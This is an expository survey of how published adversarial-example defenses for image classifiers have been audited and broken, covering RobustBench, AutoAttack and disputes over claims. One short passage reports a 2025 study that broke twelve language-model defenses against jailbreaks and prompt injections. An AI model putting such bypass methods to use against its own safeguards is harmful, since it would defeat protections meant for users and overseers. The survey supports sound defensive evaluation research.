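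Pang and colleagues can't fairly be blamed for missing this last attack, which did not exist when they first published their defense. But the drop from 48% to 7% came entirely from better settings on an attack they had already used. Their long list of attacks was less thorough than it looks, because three of them were nearly the same method run for the same ten steps. If one stopped too early, the others probably did too.

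Athalye and colleagues needed new techniques to break defenses in 2018. In their 2020 audit of thirteen defenses, Tramèr and colleagues found that all the tools they needed were already well known, and that the difficulty was in choosing and adjusting them for each defense. They concluded that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

### Nine defenses that adapt at test time

The 2022 audit is especially useful because Croce and colleagues attacked each defense with and without its main idea, a procedure added to an ordinary trained model. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percentages. The limit is 8/255 except for closed-loop control, which they tested at 2/255. The last column shows how many times longer the defense takes to classify a picture than the model alone.

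| Defense | Claimed | Re-tested | Model alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | 50 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Attacking the attack | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Anti-adversaries | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Latent-distribution training | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| AID-purifier | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
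| Reversal with natural supervision | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Score-based purification | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

Chen and colleagues published the 50% figure for their defense, closed-loop control. Croce and colleagues had to retrain the model and could reproduce only 34.5% with the original attack.

All nine defenses fail the below-claim test, by 4.7 to 52.5 points. Closed-loop control, self-supervised purification, latent-distribution training and score-based purification lost the most, each more than half of its claimed accuracy, but each is still more robust than its underlying model. The other five lost much less but add no robustness. Their underlying models were already robust through adversarial training and accounted for most of the claimed accuracy.

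Four of those five scored below the model alone. Three of them were lower by two points or less, and two points is only 20 of the 1,000 test pictures the researchers generally used, so it is safer to say that these procedures didn't help than that they did harm. The fourth, AID-purifier, was 5.5 points lower.

The anti-adversaries defense could not have helped, even in principle. It changes the picture to make the model more confident in the label it would already give. If an attacker has already made the model choose the wrong label, the defense strengthens the mistake. The 12.6-point gap between the claim and the re-test came from attacks that rely on the model's confidence scores, which the defense pushes close to certainty for almost every picture. Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the final label, and the defended model scored exactly the same as the undefended one.

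Score-based purification is the defense most likely to contain a useful idea. It adds noise to the picture, then removes it with a model trained to clean up noisy pictures. This raised accuracy under attack from zero to 33.7%, but the adversarially trained model from Mądry's group reaches about 44% at the same perturbation limit without the extra computation.

### Attackers who cannot see the model

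In the main test by Mahmood and colleagues, the attacker has a share of the training pictures, varied from 1% to 100%, and can submit pictures to the defended model but sees only the labels it returns. The attacker uses these labels to train a copy of the model, makes adversarial examples for the copy, and tries them on the original. The researchers used six methods to attack the copy.

They scored each defense by how many points it added to a model's accuracy, compared with an undefended model under the same attack. Seven of the nine defenses gained less than 25 points on CIFAR-10, and seven gained less than 25 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small gray pictures of clothing. The exceptions on CIFAR-10 were Buffer Zones, which rejects a picture when several networks disagree about it, and the noise-based detector from the 2020 audit. The exceptions on Fashion-MNIST were Buffer Zones and a defense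 that applies a random series of distortions to each picture. Six defenses gained less than 25 points on both datasets.

These results don't belong in a count of breaks. Mahmood and colleagues write that their aim "is not to claim any defense is broken". They did not test the developers' own claims, and on CIFAR-10 they used a limit of 0.05, well above the usual 8/255 (about 0.031). The threshold of a 25-point gain is also arbitrary, and as they point out, no defense can reach it if the undefended model already gets 85% of the attacked pictures right.

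Four of the nine defenses had also been in the 2020 audit, so the two kinds of attacker can be compared. The noise-based detector caught nothing when the attacker knew how it worked, but it added up to 31.9 points when the attacker had to rely on a copy. It is still broken, because its developers made their claim about attackers with full knowledge. The other three defenses added little against either kind of attacker. On CIFAR-10, the diverse networks of Pang and colleagues did slightly worse than an undefended model.

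Buffer Zones did best in this audit, with a gain of 66.7 points against one of the strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, but it lowered clean accuracy by 17 points. Three of the four people who ran the audit, Mahmood, Nguyen and van Dijk, had helped to develop Buffer Zones, so an independent test would be more convincing. The random distortions also lowered clean accuracy, by 15 points on Fashion-MNIST in the version the researchers highlight.

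### What held up

Both ICLR 2018 defenses that held up use adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues think the version from Mądry's group held up because it doesn't mask gradients. Athalye and colleagues could follow its gradient normally, and their attacks succeeded on many pictures, but no more often than Mądry's group had reported. Mądry's group had trained the model on a strong many-step attack, tested it with strong attacks, and run all the checks for masking that Athalye and colleagues recommend.

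The other defense that survived is cascade adversarial training. Its developers first train one model and generate adversarial examples for it with many-step attacks. They then train a second model on those examples, together with one-step examples that take less computation and are generated during training. The defense is not very robust. At a limit of 0.015, about half the usual one, the developers claimed 16% accuracy and Athalye and colleagues measured 15%, while the model from Mądry's group scores over 70%. Cascade adversarial training survived because the audit checked whether claims were accurate, and its developers had used a strong attack and reported the low accuracy they found.

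Carlini and Wagner single out one detector as not completely broken. It runs the network thirty times with different parts randomly switched off, and flags a picture if the answers vary too much. Their first attack designed for it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered pictures. Their second attack looked for changes that would fool the network with many different sets of parts switched off, and it worked 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes had to be about five times as large as without the defense, although people still couldn't see them. On handwritten digits they were close to visible.

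Some of the thirteen defenses from 2020 also kept part of their accuracy, but mostly because of the models they were built on. Mixup inference blends each picture with others before classifying it. Its developers measured about 57% accuracy under their adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the underlying adversarially trained model achieved without blending.

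ME-Net deletes random pixels and then fills them in. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked a version that also used adversarial training, its accuracy fell from 50% to 32%. Adversarial training alone gives over 40% on the same type of network. Adversarial training needs a strong attack to generate its training examples, and ME-Net probably weakened that attack, so the model trained on examples that were too easy. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the deleting and filling in from a version without adversarial training, they couldn't reduce the remaining network's accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged pictures had apparently made it slightly more robust.

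Asymmetrical adversarial training, the defense Tramèr and colleagues had expected to survive, did best. It trains a separate detector for each class. In one version, the detectors check the answer of an ordinary classifier, and accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. In the other, the detectors choose the label themselves, and accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. The developers' attack had needlessly raised the scores of every wrong detector, when fooling one was enough. Tramèr and colleagues doubt that a better attack would lower the figures much further, because the defense is simple and shows no signs of masking, and extra steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only about one point. They still count it among the thirteen circumvented defenses because 37% is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

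### Breaks of single defenses

Researchers, often the same ones, have also attacked defenses one at a time. These breaks are weak evidence of how often defenses fail, because the attacker chooses the target and would probably not write a paper about a failed attempt, but they do show how much work it takes to break a defense.

For *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) made a screen recording of the whole process of attacking the defense. The defense plants a hidden weakness in the network during training, in the hope that attacks will exploit it and leave a recognizable trace. Its developers reported a detection score of at least 0.97 against existing attacks, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Carlini's first attack used the same formula as the developers' own adaptive attack and lowered the score to 0.46, but Carlini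 could not explain why the developers' attack had failed.

Fooling the classifier and avoiding detection often conflicted, so a change that helped with one undid progress on the other. In the second attack, Carlini worked on one goal at a time and removed the part of each step toward misclassification that would make the picture easier to detect. The score fell to 0.02. The break took two and a half hours from opening the code, and Carlini says the attacks in the 2020 audit took about as long. The developers then added more randomness and more layers. Carlini did not test the new version, so the break applies only to the original.

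In 2023 Carlini broke AI-Guardian, a defense published at a leading security conference, using attack code that the language model GPT-4 wrote entirely from his instructions. A year later Carlini reported that Sabre, another defense from the same conference series, had a bug in its evaluation code. Correcting a single line reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to zero. The developers revised the defense, and changing one more line broke the revised version too.

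### Twelve defenses for language models

The closest counterpart for language models is *The Attacker Moves Second*, from October 2025, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues. They attacked twelve recent defenses against jailbreaks, which get a model to produce content it should refuse, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in the material a model reads. They fully or substantially broke all twelve. Like Tramèr and colleagues in 2020, they chose the defenses to cover a range of techniques, so this result does not give a failure rate for language-model defenses either.

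## Leaderboards that re-test, lower and flag entries

Unlike an audit, which ends when its researchers publish, a leaderboard can keep adding defenses for years. Its maintainers run the same automatic attack on every new model, whereas breaking even one defense by hand can take hours. But an automatic attack works well only on some kinds of defense, so the maintainers have to exclude others. RobustBench, the main leaderboard for image classifiers, uses AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that Croce and Hein released in 2020 along with a re-test of more than 50 models.

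### The four attacks

A standard gradient attack changes the picture in steps of a fixed size, and a badly chosen size can ruin the attack, as it did for the developers of the diverse networks in the 2020 audit. Croce and Hein's attack sets the step size automatically. It starts with steps twice as long as the permitted change, brings the picture back within the limit after each step, and checks progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps helped, or if the best result has stopped improving, the attack halves the step size and continues from the best picture so far.

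AutoAttack runs this method with two objectives. The first is cross-entropy, the usual choice, which rises as the model gives the correct label less probability. Suppose a model gives label $i$ the score $z_i$ and turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$, and the correct label is $y$. The attack then follows the gradient

$$\nabla \text{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla z_i.$$

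If the model gives the correct label a probability $p_y$ close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0. Every term in the gradient is then close to 0, and the computer may round the whole gradient to zero. A developer could cause this by multiplying all the scores by a large number, which wouldn't change any of the model's answers. Croce and Hein found the problem in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. The model had 81.30% clean accuracy, and the cross-entropy attack lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%.

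The second objective, the logit ratio, avoids this:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The numerator is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, and the attack succeeds when this difference becomes negative. Multiplying every score by the same number scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the objective stays the same. This attack reduced the accuracy of Atzmon and colleagues' model to 41.16%.

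The other two attacks are FAB, which also uses gradients, and Square Attack, which doesn't. Square Attack changes random square patches of the picture and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to a mistake. Croce and Hein fixed all the settings in advance, at 100 steps per run for the first three attacks and 5,000 tries for Square Attack, so nobody has to tune them for a new defense.

### The 2020 re-test

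Croce and Hein took their models from 35 papers. They tested 49 deterministic models, which always give the same answer for the same picture, and six randomized ones. They tested three of the randomized models at two limits, so they had nine results for the six randomized models.

| Type of model | Results | Below the published figure | More than 10 points below | More than 30 points below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
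| Deterministic | 49 | 48 | 13 | 8 |
| Randomized | 9 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

The one exception is the model by Qin and colleagues. The paper's introduction mentions two exceptions, but its abstract and results give one.

Right after describing a test of more than 50 models, the introduction also says that 13 models lost more than 10 points, but that count excludes the randomized models. Including them, 18 of 55 models (33%) lost more than 10 points at one limit or the other. Six of the nine randomized results are a little less certain because Croce and Hein had to estimate the published figures from values at other limits.

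Counting by paper gives almost the same share. Twelve of the 35 papers, or 34%, had at least one model that fell more than 10 points short. ICLR 2020 had rejected two of the twelve, but the other ten had passed review at leading conferences.

The attack's objective explains much of the difference between the published and re-tested figures. Most papers had used the standard gradient attack or weaker versions of it, usually with cross-entropy. Croce and Hein's improved attack lowered accuracy below the published figure for only 21 of the 49 deterministic models when it used cross-entropy, but for 45 when it used the logit ratio.

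AutoAttack sometimes did as well as attacks that experts designed for a particular defense. Without any adjustment, it reduced the accuracy of one version of the diverse networks from a claimed 30.4% to zero at a limit of 0.02. Tramèr and colleagues needed several rounds of changes to their attack to reach zero at 0.01. AutoAttack also reduced the accuracy of ME-Net with adversarial training to 26.3%, compared with 32% in their audit, although the two teams may not have attacked the same trained network.

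These counts probably understate how many of the claims were false, since an attack designed for each defense might have lowered more of the scores. The selection of defenses could also bias the counts in either direction, because Croce and Hein needed working models or at least code, and several developers did not reply or could not provide either.

### Three rules for entry

RobustBench grew out of a leaderboard for AutoAttack. Earlier attempts at a standard test had serious problems. DEEPSEC, for example, averaged a model's results over several attacks instead of using the worst one. Two contests at the NeurIPS conference had fixed deadlines, so they could not include later defenses.

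Croce and colleagues, who run RobustBench, accept only models that meet three conditions:

- The model must have useful gradients, so that its output generally changes when the pixels change slightly. This excludes defenses that round pixel values, for example. Attackers can get around rounding with a substitute gradient, but they have to design it for each defense.
- The model must not use randomness. Averaging over many runs often helps an attacker, but not always enough.
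- The model must not run an optimization loop while classifying a picture. Defense-GAN is one example. Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or very expensive.

A public paper has to describe the method, and the developers have to share the trained model with the maintainers, though not with everyone else. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves, which is an advantage over published scores because an attack can be much weaker in one software library than in another. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks and measured how close each came to the best result any of them achieved. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack's main gradient method scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. A developer who used the second library could, in good faith, report a robust accuracy that was far too high.

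The rules don't exclude every defense that masks gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes networks that strongly masked their gradients even though the extra layers added in front were smooth, with no rounding or compression. The training recipe worked every time on three datasets, including ImageNet. Attacks that don't use gradients, including Square Attack, partly exposed the masking in single networks, but not in a randomized ensemble of several. RobustBench would reject the ensemble for its randomness, but a single network of this kind appears to meet all three conditions.

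### Columns and flag

Each row of RobustBench's main table gives two figures for robust accuracy. One is the score under AutoAttack, and the other is the best known score, which is the lowest that any accepted evaluation has found, whoever ran it. The maintainers have ranked models by the best known score since version 1.1, in September 2022, according to RobustBench's *Releases*.

Another column marks rows where the AutoAttack score is "potentially unreliable". AutoAttack runs Square Attack last, on the pictures that the model still classifies correctly after three gradient-based attacks. It issues a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, or more than 20 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures. A large drop caused by an attack that doesn't use gradients is a sign of gradient masking.

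Croce and colleagues introduced the warning because of k-Winners-Take-All, the defense that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer. Its developers had reported a score of 52.4%. Square Attack took more than 10 points off the score that the gradient attacks had left, lowering it to 18.50%. When the maintainers ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, the score fell to 7.40%, which confirmed the warning that 18.50% was still too high.

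But a flag doesn't prove that a defense is weak. In Croce and Hein's re-test on MNIST, Square Attack beat each of the other three attacks on eight of nine models. One of the eight was the certified model, whose proof guarantees almost all of its measured accuracy.

### The CIFAR-10 table in April 2026

The April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table has 98 defended models at the 8/255 limit.

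| What the table shows | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Best known score below the AutoAttack score | 16 | 16% |
| Best known score more than a point below | 4 | 4% |
| Best known score under 10% | 5 | 5% |
| Best known score under half of clean accuracy | 15 | 15% |
| Flagged as potentially unreliable | 2 | 2% |
| Flag "Unknown" | 31 | 32% |

Twelve of the 16 lower scores came from the developers' own tests. Eleven are for models by Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, who added another attack to AutoAttack and lowered the scores by 0.01 to 0.13 points. The other is for MixedNUTS, which combines two networks, and is 0.37 points lower. These differences are too small to matter for a count of breaks. They also suggest that a stronger attack finds little that AutoAttack misses on ordinary adversarially trained models.

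The remaining four rows lost more than a point. Three of them add a component to an existing robust model that has its own row, so comparing the two rows also tests whether the addition helped.

| Entry | AutoAttack | Best known | Model without the addition | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50 | 7.40 | not listed | Yes |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28 | 64.20 | 66.56 | Yes |
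| MeanSparse, smaller model | 72.08 | 68.94 | 71.07 | No |
| MeanSparse, larger model | 75.28 | 73.10 | 73.71 | No |

Stable Neural ODE adds a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. According to the maintainers' note, the lower score comes from an attack that makes adversarial examples on the original model and tries them on the defended one, which avoids computing gradients through the equation solver. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2022) found in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized Neural ODE Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* that solvers which adjust their step size mask gradients in a similar defense. This masking fools the standard gradient attack, but not an attack that works without gradients.

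MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals around their average. It scores lower against AutoAttack's two main gradient attacks when they use the kind of substitute gradient that Athalye and colleagues used against rounding.

All three additions score below the models they were meant to improve, so they fail the no-gain test. For the larger MeanSparse model the difference is only 0.61 points, or 61 pictures, but chance variation in AutoAttack is unlikely to explain it, since repeated runs with different random starts typically differ by about 0.02 points. The pattern also appears in RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, where the added component raised the AutoAttack score from 42.67% to 44.78%, but the best known score with it is 42.25%.

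A model's rank is therefore weak evidence that an idea added to it works. The larger MeanSparse model ranks second out of 98 because it is built on the model that ranks first. The AutoAttack and best known scores are also easy to mix up. Bunzel gives 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model on a public leaderboard, which matches the larger MeanSparse model's AutoAttack score. By best known score, the top model is the base model without MeanSparse, at 73.71%.

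### How well the flag works

The flag marks the two rows with the largest drops. In a 2024 copy of the table, only k-Winners-Take-All and Stable Neural ODE have a tick in the flag column. That copy is in *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website that uses the table as a test question for language models. MeanSparse came later, and the April 2026 table flags neither of its rows as unreliable, although their scores had been 2.18 and 3.14 points too high. The CIFAR-100 row isn't flagged either.

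Square Attack is probably too weak to reveal masking that makes the gradient attacks only a few points less effective. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in Croce and Hein's main table, it alone left robust accuracy 7 to 10 points higher than the full package did. The gradient attacks may therefore still do better than Square Attack on nearly every picture, in which case the warning won't appear. Square Attack can expose a defense like k-Winners-Take-All because the gradient attacks do so badly against it.

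Almost a third of the models have the word "Unknown" in place of a flag, probably because of their age. The automatic checks date to September 2021, according to a copy of AutoAttack's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. All 31 models come from work that appeared before then, and the maintainers apparently did not go back and run the checks on them. Four of the five models under 10% are in this group, but they don't need a warning because their scores are already close to zero.

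### Withdrawn and missing entries

RobustBench has no column for withdrawn defenses. Developers can enter a model temporarily without sharing it if they run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers mark such a score as "unverified" and reserve the right to delete it if the developers never share the model. No entry in the April 2026 table is marked "unverified". The release notes list new models, corrected results and bug fixes, but no removals, and RobustBench publishes no release notes for the website.

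A deleted row would disappear, so the only way to find one is to compare old copies of the leaderboard. All 94 defended models in the 2024 copy are still listed in April 2026. That rules out lasting removals of those models over about two years, but not earlier removals.

RobustBench's table lists 22 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255. The three that were never added had re-tested scores of 0.00%, 26.93% and 33.70%. Each was the weaker of two models from the same paper, and the table includes only the stronger one. This is reasonable on a leaderboard, where people want to see the best version of a method, but it leaves failures out of a count of models.

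The weakest entries are also harder to obtain. RobustBench offers many of its models for download in its Model Zoo, and Croce and colleagues explain that some are missing because nobody has added them yet or their developers object. The collection has 75 of the defended CIFAR-10 models but none of the 14 lowest-ranked, so researchers who use it to test a new attack will mostly test against defenses that have held up fairly well.

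Corrections can also raise a score. A release in May 2021 fixed a CIFAR-100 model that had performed poorly because the code did not rescale its input images. Anyone who had attacked the faulty copy could have blamed the defense for the maintainers' mistake.

### What the table can show about failure

The table omits the figures that developers originally published, so it can't show how many claims were false. Only 15 of its 98 models fail the half-of-clean test, compared with 13 of 25 in Croce and Hein's main CIFAR-10 table.

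Nearly all of the 15 models that fail the test are old. By the dates in the table, 14 of the 44 models from 2020 or earlier fail (32%), compared with one of the 54 from 2021 or later (2%). The one recent failure is a compressed network, which gives up some accuracy to be smaller.

Defenses may have kept failing after 2020 without appearing in the table. Croce and Hein had already tested 25 of the 44 older models. They obtained those 25 by going through papers and asking developers, so weak defenses were included along with strong ones. After 2020, developers could run AutoAttack themselves before deciding whether to submit, and those who got a bad result had little reason to submit a model that would rank near the bottom. Better defenses probably explain part of the change too, since training on extra or generated pictures has raised scores considerably, but the table doesn't show how much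 each effect contributed.

The entry rules have an even larger effect. Of the nine defenses in the 2018 audit, the rules exclude thermometer encoding and Guo and colleagues' image transformations, some of which block gradients while others are random. They also exclude stochastic activation pruning and random resizing for their randomness, and PixelDefend and Defense-GAN because both search for a replacement image. The detector based on distances between neighbors can't be listed because it isn't a classifier. That leaves the two forms of adversarial training, which were the two defenses that held up. A leaderboard with these rules in 2018 could have listed every eligible defense from the audit and recorded no breaks, although seven of the nine had been fully or partly broken.

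In Croce and Hein's tests, seven of the nine results for randomized defenses were more than 10 points below the published figure, compared with 13 of 49 for deterministic ones. The randomized results come from only three papers, so the exact difference doesn't mean much.

The four models that RobustBench accepted and that lost more than a point come close to breaking its rules. k-Winners-Take-All has gradients, but its output jumps when the set of largest signals changes. MeanSparse needed the same kind of substitute gradient as the defenses that the first rule excludes. Stable Neural ODE solves an equation for every picture, and Croce, Gowal and colleagues included it in their 2022 audit.

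Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard and could discourage some lines of research. They argue that a reliable score matters more than accepting every defense, because no standard attack works well on the kinds of defense the rules exclude. They say they will relax the rules if such an attack appears. This is a good argument for a leaderboard meant to find the best training methods. But because of these exclusions, the share of weak models on the leaderboard can't be used as the failure rate of published defenses.

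The maintainers also welcome adaptive attacks as a complement to AutoAttack. The best known column lets anyone lower a score, and in the MeanSparse rows it corrected mistakes that the flag missed. But so far, only four of the 98 models have a best known score more than a point below AutoAttack's, and the maintainers ran the attack themselves for at least one of the four. For the other 94, the table doesn't show whether adaptive attacks failed or nobody tried one. The invitation also covers only listed models, so it doesn't help test defenses that the rules exclude.

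The leaderboard has also grown slowly, gaining only four CIFAR-10 models between the 2024 copy and April 2026. It lists no work more recent than 2024, so it doesn't cover the CIFAR-10 defenses published in 2025 and 2026. As of a September 2025 check, Ecosyste.ms recorded the last change to the project's code on March 31, 2025.

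## Where breaks are recorded, and how totals are quoted

The website RobustML launched in 2018. Unlike RobustBench, it starts each entry with the published claim and has a column for outside tests of that claim. It also accepts defenses that an automatic attack can't handle. But its lists contain nothing newer than 2019.

### A catalog of claims and attacks

RobustML's *Adversarial Example Defenses* describes the project as a catalog of defenses "paired with attacks that break them". Volunteers maintain it, and anyone can propose a new defense or analysis through GitHub. A defense qualifies if its code is public and its developers claim that it withstands attackers with full knowledge of the model. Outside analyses must also have public code.

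Each RobustML entry lists the paper, where it appeared, a link to the code, the dataset, the threat model, the clean accuracy and the claim. The last column lists the analyses. The project also has a software package that lets a developer write a defense and its threat model in a standard form, and an attacker do the same for an attack. A single function then runs the attack against the defense. RobustML's volunteers wanted to make it easy for developers to state claims that are specific enough to test.

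The list of published defenses has 17 rows from 14 papers. A separate list of preprints on RobustML has five rows from four papers.

The fields aren't uniform across entries. The oldest entry is defensive distillation, from 2016, which trains a network on the output probabilities of an earlier one. Its threat model lets the attacker change up to 112 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit by any amount. The claimed attack success rate is 0.45%, whereas most other entries give an accuracy. Two ImageNet entries count only images that the underlying model already classified correctly, so their claimed accuracies of 81% and 86% can't be compared directly with the 75% in a third entry.

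That third defense, which trains a network to remove adversarial changes, is listed at 75% accuracy both with and without an attack. One of the preprints drops only from 77.32% to 76.06%, while the model from Mądry's group drops from 87% to 46%. When a defense loses so little accuracy, it is more likely that the attack was weak than that the defense works. Listing both numbers side by side makes these cases easy to spot.

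PixelDefend, which purifies an input by searching near it for a more probable image, is an example of an entry. Its developers presented it at ICLR 2018 and claimed 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255. Athalye and colleagues attacked it at the same limit and reduced its robust accuracy to 9%, which is 61 points below the claim and far below half of the clean accuracy.

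Anyone recording the result would still need to check which version of PixelDefend reached 70%, since the entry doesn't include this. PixelDefend's developers also proposed combining it with adversarial training, and the 9% is for PixelDefend alone. If the 70% is for the combined version, the two figures belong to different models.

RobustML lists six of the nine defenses in the 2018 audit. Five are easy to match with the audit's results, which the table gives as percentages. Each re-test stayed within the claimed limit.

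| Defense | Claim in RobustML | Claimed limit | Re-tested | Limit in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's group | 46 | 8/255 | 47 | 0.031 (8/255) |
| PixelDefend | 70 | 8/255 | 9 | 0.031 (8/255) |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 79 | 8/255 | 30 | 0.031 (8/255) |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 51 | 4/255 | 9 | 0.015 (just under 4/255) |
| Random resizing | 86 | 10/255 | 0 | 0.031 (8/255) |

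The sixth is the set of image transformations by Guo and colleagues. RobustML gives the defense's limit as an average normalized distance of 0.06, while Athalye and colleagues use a root-mean-square distance, so comparing the two requires converting one into the other.

A paper can contain several figures that might count as its claim, and whoever fills in the entry has to choose one. The entry for random resizing lists a claim of 86%, but the developers' own attack with a small set of fixed resizings had left accuracy at 32.8%, probably on a different model. Using the lower figure would reduce the size of the failure from 86 points to about 33.

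RobustML lacks three defenses from the audit: Defense-GAN, cascade adversarial training and the detector based on distances between neighbors. So even for the conference held in its first year, the catalog was missing a third of the audited defenses. Its rule about public code would also have kept out most of the breaks in the 2017 audit, because the developers of seven of the ten detectors had not released their code.

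### Lists that leave out the breaks

Nicholas Carlini's list of all papers on adversarial examples, the best-known list in the field, is much longer than RobustML's but doesn't record breaks. It reached 13,697 entries before updates stopped in September 2025. Waseda University's *New pages* announced a continuation, which a program updates every week. The continuation had added 2,806 papers by September 1, 2026.

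The program is a simple text classifier trained on Carlini's list. It gives each new paper a percentage for how likely it is to belong on that list. Waseda University's page shows every paper that scores at least 40%, with its percentage, title and authors' names. In tests on papers held back from training, the classifier ranked a paper from Carlini's list above one from outside it about 99.8% of the time. A score of 99% means that the paper is very probably on topic, but the score does not measure how robust a defense is.

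The page lists attacks and defenses as separate entries with no links between them. For example, the August 2026 section includes *Breaking the Assumptions: Auditing Input-Side Jailbreak Defenses Against Semantic Attacks*. A reader can tell from the title that the paper tests other people's defenses, but not which ones. If those defenses are also on the page, their own entries would not show that they had been tested.

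Among lists still in use, RobustBench comes closest to having a column for breaks, which the copy in *Initial Query* labels "Best known robust accuracy". To find out whether a claim failed, a reader has to look up the claim in the defense's paper and compare it with that figure.

### Where to find a break

Breaks mostly appear in papers by the attackers, which usually cover several defenses at once. Carlini, Rando and colleagues explain that researchers don't normally consider breaking one defense a research contribution, so attack papers tend to present a new kind of failure that affects many defenses. Someone who breaks a single defense therefore has little reason to write it up, so recorded breaks probably undercount the defenses that have been broken.

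Breaks can be hard to find. The titles of the 2018 and 2020 audits don't name any of the defenses, so a search for "PixelDefend" in paper titles would find the paper that proposed it but not the one that broke it. Other breaks are reported in places such as a contest page, a blog post or a later version of a preprint. ICLR publishes its reviews and lets outsiders comment on them, so a break can also appear under a paper's reviews, where people who only download the paper won't see it.

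In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) tries to encourage more people to publish breaks by offering dinner to anyone who breaks a new defense from one of four leading security conferences before he does. Defenses from machine-learning conferences don't qualify because those conferences publish too many. He thinks hundreds of people, perhaps thousands, could do this work, and finds it "wild" that dozens aren't racing to do it.

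### What developers do after a break

In the 2020 audit by Tramèr and colleagues, all but one group of developers acknowledged that the attacks worked, which makes these breaks more certain than most. However, these acknowledgments appear in the attackers' paper and do not correct the developers' own papers.

Developers who correct an inflated figure may also find their papers harder to publish. Carlini, in *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving*, complains that reviewers reject papers whose results aren't amazing or don't cover every threat model, even though a paper that claims strong results under all threat models is almost always wrong.

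The dispute over Sabre, the 2024 defense with a bug in its evaluation code, went much less smoothly than the 2020 audit. Sabre's paper reported more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits at a limit of 0.5, where no model can do better than 10%. It also reported 94% accuracy under attack but only 83% without one. The developers said their defense removes noise and so improves accuracy. Carlini replied that, if so, leaving the picture unchanged would be a stronger attack than the ones they had used, so their attacks must have been very weak.

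After Carlini's first break, the developers said their released code was incomplete. Their new version contained a component that the paper didn't describe. They said they had left it out of the paper for lack of space and because it wasn't fundamental to the method. Carlini argues that these explanations are inconsistent, because the defense has no robustness without the component.

Carlini then broke the second version, and the developers said another fix was on its way. He emailed them six times in six weeks and asked the conference's program chairs for help, but got no details. In late May 2024 the developers released a third version that changed about 300 lines of code, and the paper doesn't mention these changes either. Carlini broke this version by disabling one line.

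A tally could record this as one break or three. One is better if the tally counts published papers, because only the first version is close to what the paper describes. The later versions show that the developers had not found a quick repair, but they are not two more published defenses. It would help if every recorded break gave the date and version of the code attacked. Otherwise, developers can reply that the attack was on an old version, and readers can't check.

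Later papers can also cite a broken defense for good reasons. Mahmood and colleagues, for example, cited the 2020 breaks because they wanted to know whether the defenses might still work against a weaker attacker. Simply counting citations made after a break would therefore overstate how many researchers hadn't heard about the break.

### Two totals of "over thirty"

Carlini, Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that later analysis had shown over 30 published, peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective. In 2024, Carlini had put his personal total of broken defenses at over 30 published ones, plus a dozen or so unpublished ones. The two totals cover partly different defenses.

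The 2025 total is based on five cited studies: the audits of 2017, 2020 and 2022, and two papers by Carlini from 2020 and 2023, which match the breaks of the honeypots defense and AI-Guardian. It leaves out the 2018 audit. Carlini's personal total would include the 2018 audit but not the 2022 one, which he did not work on. The table adds up the breaks in these studies and the break of Sabre.

| Study | Defenses | Papers | Cited for the 2025 total? | Carlini took part? |
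|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 audit | 10 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| 2018 audit | 7 | 7 | No | Yes |
| 2020 audit | 13 | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| 2022 audit | 9 | 9 | Yes | No |
| Honeypots | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| AI-Guardian | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Sabre | 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **42** | **39** | **34 defenses, 31 papers** | **33 defenses, 30 papers** |

Both totals are just above thirty, and they share 25 defenses. Adding the totals would count those 25 twice and give 67 defenses instead of 42. Carlini links to eleven of his own attack papers, so his full count probably includes some that aren't in the table.

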